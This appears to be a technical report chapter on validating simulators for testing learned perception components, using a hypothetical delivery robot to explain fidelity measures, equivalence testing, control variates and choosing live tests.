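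The researchers also compared real images with other real images, which made this result more convincing. They split each set into three parts of about 1,400 cones each. For the detector trained on real images, the real parts differed negligibly from the simulated parts and from each other. However, only about half the cones had a similar patch in comparisons between real and simulated parts, while about 60% did in comparisons between parts of the same kind.

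They also tested whether grouping cones is better than comparing them one by one. They rendered the same drive with random camera errors of about one degree and one centimetre, so the simulated sets were practically the same. The one-by-one comparison still found a larger difference than the group comparison. Testers who compare cones one by one using imperfectly matched pairs could therefore blame a simulator for errors in their own measurements.

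The results are less encouraging for a second setting, a hallway. The detector trained on simulated images performed about the same in the simulated laboratory and the simulated hallway, but its performance varied more between the real ones. In some comparisons between the laboratory and the simulated hallway, fewer than 20% of the green cones overlapped, and more complex scenes were less likely to have a match. A team that uses this method should list the unmatched cases, since they may include the ones it most needs to test.

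The method has some weaknesses because it relies on labels. It scores only labelled cones, so a detector that often reported cones on an empty floor would not be penalised. And because similarity depends only on the positions of the boxes, a cone in bright light can match one in deep shadow. If the real images contain more shadow, the method will count the resulting difference as an effect of the camera model.

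### Counting only the errors that matter

Two outputs can differ in ways that don't matter for safety, and safety-aware fidelity ignores those differences. Suppose an emergency-braking system receives an image with one car close ahead and another far away. If the detector misses both cars in the photograph but only the far one in the simulated image, the simulated image fails the test because it doesn't reproduce a dangerous mistake. If the detector misses the near car in both, the simulated image passes, even if the results for the far car differ.

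Cheng and colleagues tried this on 90 KITTI photographs and three standard detectors. They used neural networks to make three synthetic versions of each photograph, one of which resembled the Carla driving simulator. They then counted the large objects that a detector found in either the photograph or its synthetic version, but not both. When they adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the Carla-style images, the SSD300 detector had between 105 and 130 such disagreements, depending on the settings. Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, had at least 215 on the same images. The settings that minimised disagreements differed between detectors, and also between large objects and all objects. A team that has tuned its renderer for one detector should therefore tune it again for another.

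The researchers chose the best settings using the same 90 images they used to report the results, so the improvement might be smaller on new images. They also acknowledge that their definition of what matters was crude. They ignored every object below a certain size, assuming it was too far away to be dangerous. But a distant pedestrian may be close in five seconds, and a planner may need the early detections to estimate which way that person is walking. A simulator can pass this test even if it gets those early detections wrong.

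They could not control the number and positions of the cars when they generated images from written descriptions with DALL-E 3, so they had no matching objects to compare. Instead, they compared the share of nearby objects that the detector missed in each set of images. Any team without matching objects can do this, but equal shares do not show that the detector misses the same kinds of object in both sets.

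### Comparing what happens inside the component

To measure internal-feature fidelity, testers record the network's intermediate features for the real and simulated images and compare them, for example by the angle between the two lists of numbers. A pass shows that the network processes the images similarly up to that layer, but the outputs may still differ because later layers may amplify a small difference. The comparison also weights all features equally, regardless of how much they affect the output, so an important difference in a few features can be hidden among thousands of others.

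Without pairs, testers can compare the whole collection of real images with the whole collection of simulated ones. The best-known measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which treats the features of each collection as a normal distribution:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The features usually come from Inception, a general-purpose image classifier, so a good score shows only that the collections have similar Inception features. The component under test may still respond to them differently. A related measure, the kernel inception distance, does not assume that the features are normally distributed.

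Testers can also train a small classifier to tell real from simulated images using the component's features, then measure its accuracy on images it did not train on. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, while 100% means the classifier separates the two collections perfectly. Both collections need similar content, because otherwise the classifier may just learn that one of them contains more lorries.

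High accuracy in classifying inputs as simulated or real shows that the component's features differ between the two, but not that the difference is harmful. Suppose a component has two normally distributed features and its detections depend only on the first. If the simulator shifts the second feature by three standard deviations, a classifier can tell simulated inputs from real ones 93% of the time, even though the detections don't change.

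Low classifier accuracy doesn't prove safety either. Suppose instead that the simulator lowers the first feature by 0.2 standard deviations. The best possible classifier can then tell simulated from real images only 54% of the time, and random guessing would do at least that well on 200 test images about one time in seven. But if pedestrians' scores normally average two standard deviations above the detection threshold, the shift raises the share of pedestrians the detector misses from 2.3% to 3.6%.

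To find out whether a difference between simulated and real images affects the detections, testers can shift the features of real images in the direction that separates the two collections and run the component's remaining layers on the result. If the detections change, the component uses that difference.

### Comparing the evidence behind the answer

Decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) is meant to compare only the parts of the image that determined the component's output. Testers look for the smallest change to the image that would shift the output, and assume that the component relied on the parts that had to change.

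In the version that Safaei and colleagues now use, y(x) is a single number that summarises the output, such as the steering value. They set a target y* that differs from y(x) by 0.1, then gradually adjust a copy x′ of the image to reduce

(y(x′) − y*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

The first term pushes the output towards the target and the second keeps the change small. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the third term discourages speckled changes. The search takes 60 or 80 steps. It selects the candidate that changed the image least among those that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift. If none does, it selects the one that shifted the output most. The map M(x) records how much each pixel changed, averaged over the colour channels.

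The researchers compute one map for the real image and one for the simulated image, and average each over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. DFF is the mean squared difference between the two grids, so a lower value means better agreement.

A single number doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, therefore added a version that works with concepts such as road, sky and building. A separate network labels each cell of the grid with one of 19 concepts. The importance of concept k is

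c_k = (total map weight in the cells labelled k) / (number of cells labelled k),

or zero if no cell has that label. C-DFF is the mean squared difference between the real and simulated importances. Suppose road covers 40 cells in both images, with a total weight of 2.0 in the real one and 0.8 in the simulated one. Its importance falls from 0.05 to 0.02, so developers should look at how the simulator draws roads. On pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a newer edition of the rendered copy, a steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky in the rendered images than in the real ones, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings.

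The concept version is least reliable for small objects. A pedestrian may fill only a few cells of the coarse grid, or none. If the label disappears from one image's grid but not the other's, the pedestrian's importance in that image becomes zero, which looks like a real shift in evidence. Mistakes by the labelling network can have the same effect. Many of the steering maps may also not show a change that shifts the output as intended. In a check on 50 rendered images, the typical search for the steering network ended 0.404 from its target, while the researchers' threshold for convergence was 0.08.

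Testers also need a tolerance. Safaei and colleagues suggested in 2025 basing it on the differences between matched real images, which would be a meaningful standard. In their experiments, however, they set it so that 90% or 95% of the real–synthetic pairs in a calibration set passed, so even a very poor simulator would pass at that rate on that set. Such a tolerance can identify unusually bad images, but it can't show that the typical image is good enough.

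### Do matching outputs mean matching evidence?

The most detailed test of these measures comes from a 2026 preprint, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. Safaei and colleagues asked whether measures that take less computation can predict agreement on evidence. They trained ten image generators to turn labelled outlines of Virtual KITTI 2 scenes into full images. One learned only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI 2 picture, while the other nine also had training objectives based on matching outputs, evidence maps or concepts.

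The experiment ran three fixed perception models on 96 real KITTI photographs and on the ten generated versions of each. One model estimates a steering value, and the other two mark the drivable area and the lane lines. If matching outputs reliably indicated matching evidence, the rank correlation between the output score and DFF would be close to −1, because a higher output score means better agreement and a higher DFF means worse agreement.

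| Perception model | Correlation on the 96 main pairs | Correlation on 60 pairs from two other scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 |

On the main pairs, better agreement on steering went with slightly worse agreement on evidence. Similarity in appearance was not much more useful for predicting agreement on evidence. The correlation between LPIPS and DFF was at most 0.22 in either direction, and a comparison of the models' internal features had a correlation of at most 0.20. The main exception was the drivable-area model on the two other scenes, where the correlation between SSIM and DFF was −0.41.

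The researchers also found that 426 of 2,880 evaluations (14.8%) had a good rank for appearance and outputs but a poor one for evidence. They would have expected 13.5% if the two rankings had been unrelated.

These results support the claim that the measures capture different things, but they are weaker evidence that a simulator often produces the right answer for the wrong reason, because most of the answers did not match. The average overlap between the real and synthetic drivable areas was 0.38 for the basic generator and 0.58 for the best one. The researchers required at least 0.7 in their 2025 paper, so a typical pair would have failed the output test before anyone computed a map. A more useful experiment would include only pairs with closely matching outputs and measure how often their evidence differs.

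The highest overlap also came from a generator that the researchers classed as a failure. Its images were the furthest from the pictures it was supposed to reproduce. A team that chose a generator only by its output scores on drivable area or lane lines would have picked it. When the researchers left out the three failed generators, the correlations for both tasks moved even closer to zero, so those failures did not cause the weak relationship.

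The images also came from generators that imitate a renderer rather than from an ordinary driving simulator. The 96 photographs cover only three scenes, and no model controlled a car.

### A planted clue

Weak correlations could also mean that DFF measures nothing. To rule this out, Safaei and colleagues built a test case in which they knew which part of the image was useful for predicting steering. They added a small patch to the top left of each image and made its brightness encode the correct steering value. They trained one copy of the steering model so that only the patch was useful, and another so that only the road was.

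On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch to match the original model's prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, with an output score of 0.66, so output fidelity could not distinguish them. But the map for the copy that used the patch gave the patch 3.5 times the weight it would get from an even spread, while the map for the copy that used the road gave it 0.7 times. The DFF between the original and the patch copy was about twice that between the original and the road copy.

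This shows that the maps can reveal a strong, localised change in what a steering model uses. It does not test the intended use directly, because it compares different models on the same images. A tester would compare one model on real and simulated images. The researchers could not build a similar case for the other two models. In an earlier attempt to plant false clues in the synthetic images, they computed the maps in a simpler way and found no significant response. They attribute this to the simpler method but have not yet repeated the test with the proper one.

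### Using the maps to improve the simulator

If DFF identifies a simulator's errors, developers might reduce them by adjusting the simulator until DFF falls. Safaei and colleagues call this calibration. In 2025, they reported that when they trained a small network to choose a generator's settings, average DFF on new images fell for all three models, by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines.

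The preprint reports no such benefit. None of the nine specially trained generators had significantly better evidence agreement than the basic one. The most favourable differences were at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and their intervals included both modest improvement and modest deterioration.

The researchers retrained the generators' internal parameters instead of adjusting a few settings, and they used a stricter set of test images, so they can't tell which change removed the benefit. They had also shortened the search for the maps during training to save computing time, and the generators may have learned from poor maps as a result. For now, a team has little reason to expect that training a generator on DFF will make it a better test tool.

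### The problem of noisy maps

Explanation maps are an unreliable basis for measurement. The map for the same network and image can change with the method, the starting point or the number of search steps. So a difference between the real and simulated maps may come from the mapping method rather than the component.

Safaei and colleagues reply with several checks. They repeated the search from five slightly altered starting points on six images, and the maps stayed similar, with average rank correlations of 0.82 for steering and above 0.9 for the other two models. They also replaced the steering network's learned weights with random ones, and the new maps still had a correlation of 0.56 with the original ones. The maps therefore depend on the training, but also partly on the image itself.

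Finally, they recomputed the evidence distances with a simpler method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The relationship between outputs and evidence was again weak. For the drivable-area model, the two methods agreed well about which pairs had different evidence, with a correlation of 0.87 between their distances. But the correlation was only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The researchers conclude that DFF can screen a large set of images but can't score each generator precisely.

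That concession also affects their main result, because noise in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else. For a rough calculation, suppose both methods are equally noisy estimates of the same thing. The strongest correlation either could have with another measure is then the square root of their correlation with each other. This limit is about 0.36 for steering and 0.33 for lane lines, so even a perfect relationship between outputs and evidence would appear weak. For drivable area it is 0.93, so noise can't explain a correlation as small as −0.14. The drivable-area model therefore provides most of the support for the claim that matching outputs don't imply matching evidence.

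Even for that model, DFF depends mostly on how much the image had to change and less on where it changed. To check whether this explained the weak correlations, the researchers recomputed them with a distance that ignores the total amount of change. The new correlations were within 0.05 of the earlier ones.

The researchers recommend that a large difference between the maps can be a reason to hold back a simulated test or examine it more closely, but that a small one should not be taken as evidence that the system is safe. Computing a map takes about one second per image and model on a data-centre graphics processor. A team can run the output comparison first, since it takes less computation, and compute maps only for the pairs that pass.

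When a map suggests that the component relied on the wrong part of an image, testers can check by editing the image. Suppose the maps indicate that a steering network uses the sky in simulated images but the lane markings in real ones. The testers can replace the sky in the simulated images with several others, leave the road unchanged, and make the same edits to the real photographs. If the steering command changes with each new sky in the simulated images but not in the photographs, they have found a fault in the simulator without having to rely on the maps.

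## Comparing simulated runs with live tests

A robot may behave differently in the simulator than in the real world even if its detector responds the same way to simulated and real images, because the planner, brakes, delays and people on the pavement also affect the robot's behaviour. To check the simulator's predictions for the whole system, testers have to run the system live and compare the results with those from simulated runs.

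For the hypothetical delivery robot, a run is one encounter with a pedestrian, and it succeeds if the robot stays at least half a metre away. Suppose about 95% of runs succeed. The company can record an encounter on the street and recreate it in the simulator, or pick a simulated encounter and stage it with volunteers. Either way, it gets a matched pair of runs, which disagree if one succeeds and the other fails.

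### Why "no significant difference" proves little

The usual statistical test assumes that the simulator and reality agree, then calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. If the p-value is below 5%, testers reject the simulator. If it is higher, they often report that the simulator matches reality. But the Department of Defense points out in its simulation guidebook that the test can't prove the two agree, because it assumes they do.

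One of the guidebook's examples shows how little such a result can mean. The system succeeded in 8 of 22 simulated runs and 1 of 4 live runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 1, so the guidebook concludes that the evidence does not indicate an invalid simulator. With only four live runs, however, the test would have found a significant difference only if all four had succeeded. Even four failures would not have produced one.

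A simulator is more likely to pass this kind of test if the team collects less live data, and with a lot of data it can fail even if the difference is within tolerance. Suppose that over 200 matched runs the simulated robot stops an average of 1 centimetre beyond the real one, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The p-value is about 0.005, so the simulator fails the test, even though the company's tolerance is 20 centimetres.

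### Testing for agreement

In an *equivalence test*, unlike an ordinary significance test, the team assumes that the simulator is wrong by at least a stated margin and has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. The team calculates the difference between the simulated and live success rates, with a 90% confidence interval, and accepts the simulator only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the team runs two tests at the 5% level, one for a simulator that is too optimistic and one for a simulator that is too pessimistic. Too little data gives a wide interval, so a simulator compared with only four live runs fails.

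If the simulator and reality truly have the same success rate, the team needs roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × V / m²

runs, where m is the margin. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The number 1.282 comes from 80% power, meaning that a perfectly accurate simulator should pass four times out of five. V is the variance that each run or pair contributes. For matched pairs it is the share of pairs that disagree, which the company expects to be 4%. With a margin of three percentage points, the numbers are:

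| Design | V | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched pairs | 0.04 | 381 live and 381 simulated |
| Unmatched runs, equal numbers | 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 | 904 live and 904 simulated |
| Unmatched runs, unlimited simulation | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 452 live |

Matching helps because both runs in a pair have the same street and pedestrian, so the difficulty of the scene mostly cancels out.

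The company's original tolerance for close encounters was two percentage points, which would take 857 pairs to check. It therefore loosens the tolerance to three points, which takes 381 pairs, before it has any results. If 15 of those pairs disagree, the simulator passes with a 10-to-5 split and fails with an 11-to-4 split.

When a system's success rate is 95%, a margin of three percentage points allows a large error in the failure rate. A simulator could predict that 5% of encounters end too close when the real figure is nearly 8%, and still be within the margin. For a system that fails once in 10,000 runs, a useful margin would be around a hundredth of a percentage point, and the team would need tens of thousands of pairs. Collecting that many is unrealistic, so comparing success rates isn't a practical way to validate a simulator's predictions about very rare failures.

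The figure of 381 pairs is also optimistic. If the simulator's true error is one percentage point, which the company would accept, the simulator passes only about 61% of the time, and the company needs about 620 pairs to restore 80% power. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent. If the company does ten runs on each street, and outcomes on the same street have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 724. The company would make better use of the same effort by testing on more streets with fewer runs on each.

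Testers can sometimes stop early by using a *sequential test*, in which they check after every run whether they have enough evidence to decide. In the guidebook's example, such a test showed that a system's failure rate was too high after four failures in 11 runs, while a fixed-size test would have needed 50 runs. The team has to choose a sequential method in advance, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping when it passes makes a wrong approval more likely. A sequential test usually saves the most runs when the simulator is clearly bad.

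### Getting more from each live run

A simulator that fails the equivalence test can still reduce the number of live runs the company needs to estimate the robot's real success rate. The company can use the simulated result as a *control variate*, a related quantity whose average it can find without live runs.

Suppose the company makes 300 live runs and the robot succeeds in 94% of them. It recreates the same 300 encounters in the simulator, where 96% succeed. It also simulates 30,000 encounters of the same general mix, and 95% of those succeed. The 300 live encounters therefore seem to have been slightly easier than average, and the company should lower its live estimate a little. The corrected estimate is

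live average − β × (simulated average for the same runs − simulated average for all runs).

The best β is the covariance of the matched outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated ones. Here it is about 0.58, so the estimate becomes 94 − 0.58 × (96 − 95), or about 93.4%.

The correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between matched outcomes. If live and simulated runs both succeed 95% of the time and 4% of pairs disagree, both runs succeed in 93% of pairs. The covariance is then 0.93 − 0.95² = 0.0275 and the variance of each outcome is 0.0475, so ρ is about 0.58. The correction therefore reduces the estimate's variance to 66% of what it was, and the company needs about a third fewer live runs for the same precision. The saving is about 30% if it has only ten times as many extra simulated runs as live ones.

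For this to work, the simulated robot only has to succeed and fail in roughly the same encounters as the real one. The simulated success rates can be inaccurate. If the simulator overstated every rate by ten points, both simulated averages would rise by the same amount and the error would cancel. Halving the number of live runs requires a correlation ρ of about 0.71 between simulated and live outcomes. At these success rates, that means no more than about 2.8% of pairs can disagree.

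The same correction also reduces the number of live runs needed for the equivalence test. If simulated runs are unlimited and every live run has a simulated copy, the company needs about 301 live runs instead of 452.

However, the live encounters and the large simulated set must come from the same mix of conditions. If the company's scenario generator produces fewer pushchairs and dogs than real streets have, the correction brings that error into the live estimate. The estimate of ρ is also uncertain, because the company can expect only about 15 live failures in 300 pairs. The predicted saving of a third could easily turn out to be a fifth or a half.

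### How an average can hide a bad simulator

The invented simulator could pass the equivalence test and still be badly wrong in some conditions. For example, it could be wrong in deep shade, where a tenth of the encounters might take place.

| Light | Share of runs | Simulated success | Real success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary daylight | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Deep shade | 10% | 95% | 77% |
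| All runs | 100% | 95% | 95% |

In deep shade, the real robot fails in 23% of encounters, but the simulator predicts 5%. The overall failure rates are still identical, and these errors are compatible with only 4% of pairs disagreeing. At that level of disagreement, the simulator has an 80% chance of passing with 381 pairs. Only about 38 of those pairs would be in shade, with about nine real failures and two simulated ones.

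The company would notice this if it reported shade separately. The simulation guidebook recommends the more general method of putting live and simulated results into one regression, with the source of the data as a factor. An interaction between source and shade then shows that the simulator's error depends on the light. But here again, failing to find a significant difference does not prove agreement. To demonstrate agreement in shade, the company needs an equivalence test on several hundred pairs of shaded runs.

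The company can also use the simulator to forecast live results. It runs each encounter many times with small random variations, takes the share of successes as the predicted probability of success, and compares this with the live results. The guidebook distinguishes two qualities of such predictions. They are well *calibrated* if, for example, 8 out of 20 live runs succeed where the simulator gave a 40% chance. They *discriminate* well if the encounters that succeed live had higher predicted probabilities than those that fail. A simulator that predicted 95% for every encounter could be perfectly calibrated on average but would have no discrimination, which is the problem in the table.

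The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The guidebook describes scores above 0.25 as no better than flipping a coin. But for a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, predicting 95% every time gives a score of 0.0475. A simulator of that robot has to score below 0.0475, not just below 0.25, before its predictions are useful for telling safe encounters from dangerous ones.

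### Choosing which live tests to run

If the company picks 300 live encounters at random, the simulator will predict failure in only about 15 of them. The company can learn more by choosing some of its live tests based on the simulator's predictions.

Live tests of predicted failures reveal false alarms, where the simulated robot fails but the real one succeeds. Under the matched outcomes assumed above, the real robot would fail in 60% of these encounters and succeed in the other 40%. These tests are attractive because they are dramatic and each one is informative. The Defense Science Board's procedure, which includes live tests of corner cases, tends to produce many of them.

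To find false confidence, which is the more dangerous error, a team has to test encounters in which the simulator predicts success, not only those in which it predicts failure. The real robot would fail in only about 2.1% of these encounters, so a team that runs 100 of them has a 12% chance of finding no failures. Yet the group includes two-fifths of all real failures, because it contains 95% of the encounters.

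The company can estimate the real failure rate by weighting each group's result by its share of all encounters: 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2.1% = 5%. If it picks encounters at random within each group, the estimate is most precise when about 15% of the live runs (about 46 of 300) go to predicted failures, three times their natural share. The variance is then about 45% lower than with a purely random choice, a larger reduction than the control variate gives.

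Both groups come from the simulator's list of encounters, so neither contains anything that its programmers left out. The company therefore also needs live runs chosen at random from the streets where the robot will work. Those runs may include encounters missing from the simulator, such as a child on a scooter or a dog on a long lead. If the company can't recreate an encounter, it should count this as a gap in the simulator rather than drop the run from the comparison.

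Learned components also need a search for worst-case failures. The Department of Defense notes in its AI guidebook that average performance often describes such systems poorly, and that average and worst-case performance may need different test methods. For the worst case, it suggests sequential *red-teaming*, which uses each test's result to choose the next test and looks for failures that lie between the points of an ordinary test plan. Several tools automate this, but according to the guidebook they all assume that testers already have an accredited simulator. A team that is still validating its simulator can use these tools to suggest live tests, but it can't yet assume that the failures they find are real or take reassurance from finding none.

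The team should write down the simulator's predictions before the live tests. In *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* (2023), Werner, then chief scientist of the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, recommends repeatedly predicting, testing live and refining the simulator throughout a system's life. This improves the simulator, but once engineers have adjusted it to fit a set of live runs, its agreement with those runs is weak evidence that it is accurate. They need to check it against new runs or runs they set aside at the start.

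### Delays and chance

A simulator can pause the pedestrian and the robot while the detector processes an image, but in a live test both keep moving. If the detector needs 150 milliseconds per image, a real robot moving at 6 kilometres an hour travels 25 centimetres in that time, which is more than the company's tolerance of 20 centimetres for stopping points. The detector would also fall behind a camera that supplies ten images a second, so it would have to skip about a third of them.

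Replacing the robot's processor with a faster computer causes the same kind of error. An ordinary computer may also be too slow to imitate specialised hardware. Werner describes an algorithm that responds in under one microsecond on a custom-configured chip but takes 50 microseconds or more on a general-purpose processor. He argues that adding more processors in parallel cannot remove this delay, and that the simulation has to include the real hardware. The robot's delays are thousands of times longer, so the company may not need to include it. The company could instead measure the delays on the robot, including on hot days when the processor slows down, and have the simulator wait for one of the measured delays, chosen at random, before it passes on each answer.

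Runs also differ by chance. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) list several sources of randomness that make machine-learning results hard to reproduce, including the starting values of the network's parameters, the order of the training data, and differences between software library versions. Most of these act during training, so the company can avoid them by using one fixed copy of the detector, with the same libraries, for every run in the comparison.

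A live test can't hold the street constant the way a simulator can. The AI guidebook points out that when tiny changes in input can sharply change a model's output, testers may be unable to reproduce a test exactly. A volunteer who walks the same line twice will swing her arms differently, and a moving cloud may change the light between runs.

The company should therefore stage some encounters live twice and count how often the two runs give different results. If 3% of the repeated live runs differ, even a perfect simulator would differ from the live test in about 3% of pairs, so the observed 4% is close to the best possible result. If repeated live runs almost never differ, most of the 4% is due to simulator error. The track experiment by Stocco and colleagues had no such repeats.

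A simulator that starts from the same random seed gives the same result every time, which makes bugs easier to find, but a single result can't show that an encounter is a close call. Running each encounter with many seeds estimates the probability of each outcome. Averaging those runs also makes the simulator a better control variate, because the average contains less noise than one run. In the extreme case where chance explains all the disagreement between simulated and live runs, averaging would raise ρ from 0.58 to 0.76 and the saving in live runs from a third to 58%.

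### When small errors grow

Small errors in a closed-loop test can fade or build up, and a simple formula shows when. Let e(t) be the gap between the simulated and real positions after t time steps, and suppose that

e(t+1) = k × e(t) + b,

where b is the new error that the simulator adds at each step and k is how much of the old gap survives. With ten steps a second and b equal to 1 centimetre, the gap after ten seconds depends heavily on k.

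| k | What happens to an existing gap | Gap after 10 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | The system corrects it | 10 cm |
| 1 | It stays | 1 m |
| 1.03 | It grows | 6 m |

A simulator error that is harmless in the first case can be ruinous in the last. A robot that steers towards the middle of the pavement corrects its sideways position, so k is below 1 in that direction. Nothing corrects its progress along the street, so a simulated robot that is slightly too fast gets further and further ahead of the real one, and may meet a pedestrian at a different point. The value of k depends on the whole loop, including the learned component, so a new detector can raise it even if the simulator hasn't changed. An old measurement of how closely the paths matched may then no longer hold.

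A small error can put the simulated and real robots on very different paths. If a pedestrian stands in the middle of the pavement, an error of 2 centimetres may determine whether the robot passes on the left or the right. The two paths are then more than a metre apart, although both may be safe. In another encounter, the paths may differ by only 2 centimetres, but the real robot fails because it passes 49 centimetres from the pedestrian, while the simulated one succeeds at 51. Testers need to compare both paths and outcomes, because either comparison can mislead on its own.

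The simulation guidebook reports that there appears to be no consensus among statisticians on how best to compare whole paths, and it advises against two common methods. One is to reduce each run to a few summary numbers, which discards the order of events. The other is to simulate a run many times and check whether the live run falls within the spread of the results. A very imprecise simulator does well on that check because its spread is wide. The guidebook is more favourable towards methods that treat each run as a curve and estimate how the disagreement varies with the test conditions.

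To find where a gap starts, the company can restart the simulation from the robot's real recorded state every second or two and measure how fast the simulated and real paths separate. If they separate quickly from every starting point, the simulator's physics or delays are probably wrong. If they separate only near parked vans, the engineers can look for the cause there. A complete run from a single starting point makes these causes hard to distinguish.

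Another problem is that recorded pedestrians don't react to the simulated robot. Suppose a woman on the street stepped aside because the real robot kept moving. If the simulated robot brakes a little earlier, the simulated woman still follows her recorded path and steps aside, even though the robot has stopped. If the robot instead goes a different way and she walks into it, the collision is a false alarm that has nothing to do with the detector. The company could program its pedestrians to react, but then it would have to check those reactions against real people as well.

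### Conditions nobody has tested live

The AI guidebook warns that statistical methods cannot validate a simulator where live data are missing and the response may be very nonlinear. This warning applies especially to whole-system tests. A method that fills gaps between tests must assume something about how the system behaves in them, usually that performance changes smoothly. Aircraft mostly meet this assumption, and engineers know the main exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. According to the guidebook, in most cases no theory predicts where a learned component will change abruptly, and its failures can be scattered throughout the range of conditions. Standard experimental designs therefore tend to make systems with learned components look more predictable than they are.

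Suppose the detector fails only when the sun's height is within a certain band one degree wide. If the company tests every five degrees, it has a one-in-five chance of hitting the band. If the failure also requires the sun's direction and the brightness of the pavement to lie in similarly narrow bands, a grid that varies all three has less than a 1% chance of hitting it. If every test misses the failure, a smooth curve through the results would predict success everywhere, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Repeating the same tests would only make the estimate more precise at the points already tested.

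The Department's simulation guidebook, published three months later, is less strict. It says that statistical models can be useful for extrapolating to conditions where live data cannot be collected, with experts judging the value of the result. Werner goes further, arguing that established physical laws and a limited number of live tests can together support credible predictions outside the tested conditions. He cites NASA, which tests small aircraft models in a wind tunnel and scales the results to full size using a continually checked airflow model. He also cites the US nuclear weapons programme, which has relied on simulation since underground test explosions ended in the 1990s and checks its simulations against current experiments and records of the old explosions.

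These positions can be reconciled. Werner's examples work because the same laws hold inside and outside the tested range. The delivery company can use this argument for braking on a slightly steeper hill, where the physics is well known. It has no comparable law for how a neural network processes an image of a pedestrian against low sun, so the stricter warning seems right for the detector. Werner acknowledges that even physical laws have limits, giving the example of Newton's mechanics, which is inaccurate near the speed of light and at microscopic scales.

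The company can still collect real data in a region where it has no live runs. For example, it can push a camera along the pavement in low sun, without the robot, and run the detector on the recordings. The results would show how the detector responds, and the company could use them in its simulator. It would still have no direct evidence of how the complete robot behaves there, but it would no longer be extrapolating the behaviour of the detector, which is the part of the system it understands least.

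### Chains of simulators

A team with several simulators of increasing fidelity may try to link the crudest one to reality through the others. The robot company might have an object-list simulator, an image simulator, and a test bench that feeds simulated images to the robot's real processor. It could compare each with the next, and only the bench with live runs. Seif and colleagues argue for combining evidence from models of different fidelity in this way, because contractors, developers and military users now test at different levels of realism and struggle to combine their results. Their paper is a perspective with an illustrative example about detecting targets in images, so it is more an argument for trying the approach than evidence that it works.

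The errors along such a chain can add up. If each of the three links passes an equivalence test with a margin of three percentage points, the object-list simulator could still be nearly nine points from reality. To keep the total within three points, the company has to divide that margin among the links, and it should give most of it to the live link. Suppose it allows 0.25 points for each of the two links between simulators and 2.5 points for the live link, and that 4% of pairs disagree at every link. The links between simulators then need about 55,000 pairs each, and the live link needs 549. At half a minute a run, the bench would take about 19 days. On this calculation, the chain needs more live runs than the 381 for a direct comparison, but the company validates all three simulators with one set of live runs.

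Rerunning a sample of tests at a higher level of detail also makes rather wasteful use of the better simulator. In a 2018 paper on validating automated vehicles, Koopman and Wagner proposed that higher-fidelity tests should instead check the assumptions and simplifications of the lower-fidelity ones. For example, the robot's object-list simulator might assume that the detector misses pedestrians in dark coats no more often than other pedestrians. The company could test that assumption directly with a few hundred images of people in different coats, whereas thousands of general runs might include very few dark coats. The live tests could then focus on the image simulator's assumptions, such as how the camera adjusts when the robot leaves a tunnel.

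This seems a better use of scarce live runs, but it works only for assumptions somebody has written down. With a learned component, nobody has a full list of the features it uses, so engineers won't have thought to mention some of the simulator's important simplifications. The company still needs random live runs to catch those.

Agreement between simulators can also be misleading if they share parts. If all three of the company's simulators use the same program to move pedestrians, and that program never makes anyone stop suddenly to look at a phone, all three will miss that behavior and comparing them won't reveal the error. A scoring scheme in the simulation guidebook reflects this concern. It rates trust in a simulator from 0 to 9 and caps the score at the rank of the best data used for comparison. Software- and hardware-in-the-loop results rank at 6, tests of the live system at 8, and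 data from real operations at 9. Under this scheme, the object-list simulator can't score above 6 if it is compared only with the test bench, however closely their results agree.

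## Building a dedicated simulation driver

The delivery company still does not know how its camera detector performs in scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. Its old simulator produces unsuitable images, and a test that starts from an object list skips the detector. If the approval has to cover these scenes, the company needs a new simulation driver that can supply realistic images to a learned component.

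The Department of Defense says in its AI guidebook that building and validating such a driver could be a long, complex and expensive project in itself. Besides the problems with hidden features, timing and missing live data, it notes that the randomness of sensors, motors and processing times is hard to imitate. The guidebook gives no cost figure, so a team has to estimate the cost from the driver's parts.

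### What the driver contains

| Part | What it has to get right | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Streets, surfaces, weather, light, and how people look and move | Surveys and recordings, artists, programmers |
| Sensor model | Lens, exposure, noise, and the camera's own image processing | Laboratory measurements, optics specialists, help from the camera's maker |
| Timing | When each image arrives and each answer leaves | Measurements on the real robot, computers fast enough to keep up |
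| The system's own software and processors | Nothing, if they are the real ones | Rights to the software, spare hardware, staff to install every update |

Modelling the environment usually takes far more work than it did in the old simulator. An object list needs only four facts about a pedestrian, but an image must also show the person's body, gait, clothes, shadow and anything they are carrying. The company also has to know how common each variation is on its streets, because a simulation driver that produced mostly young adults in bright jackets would overstate the detector's performance.

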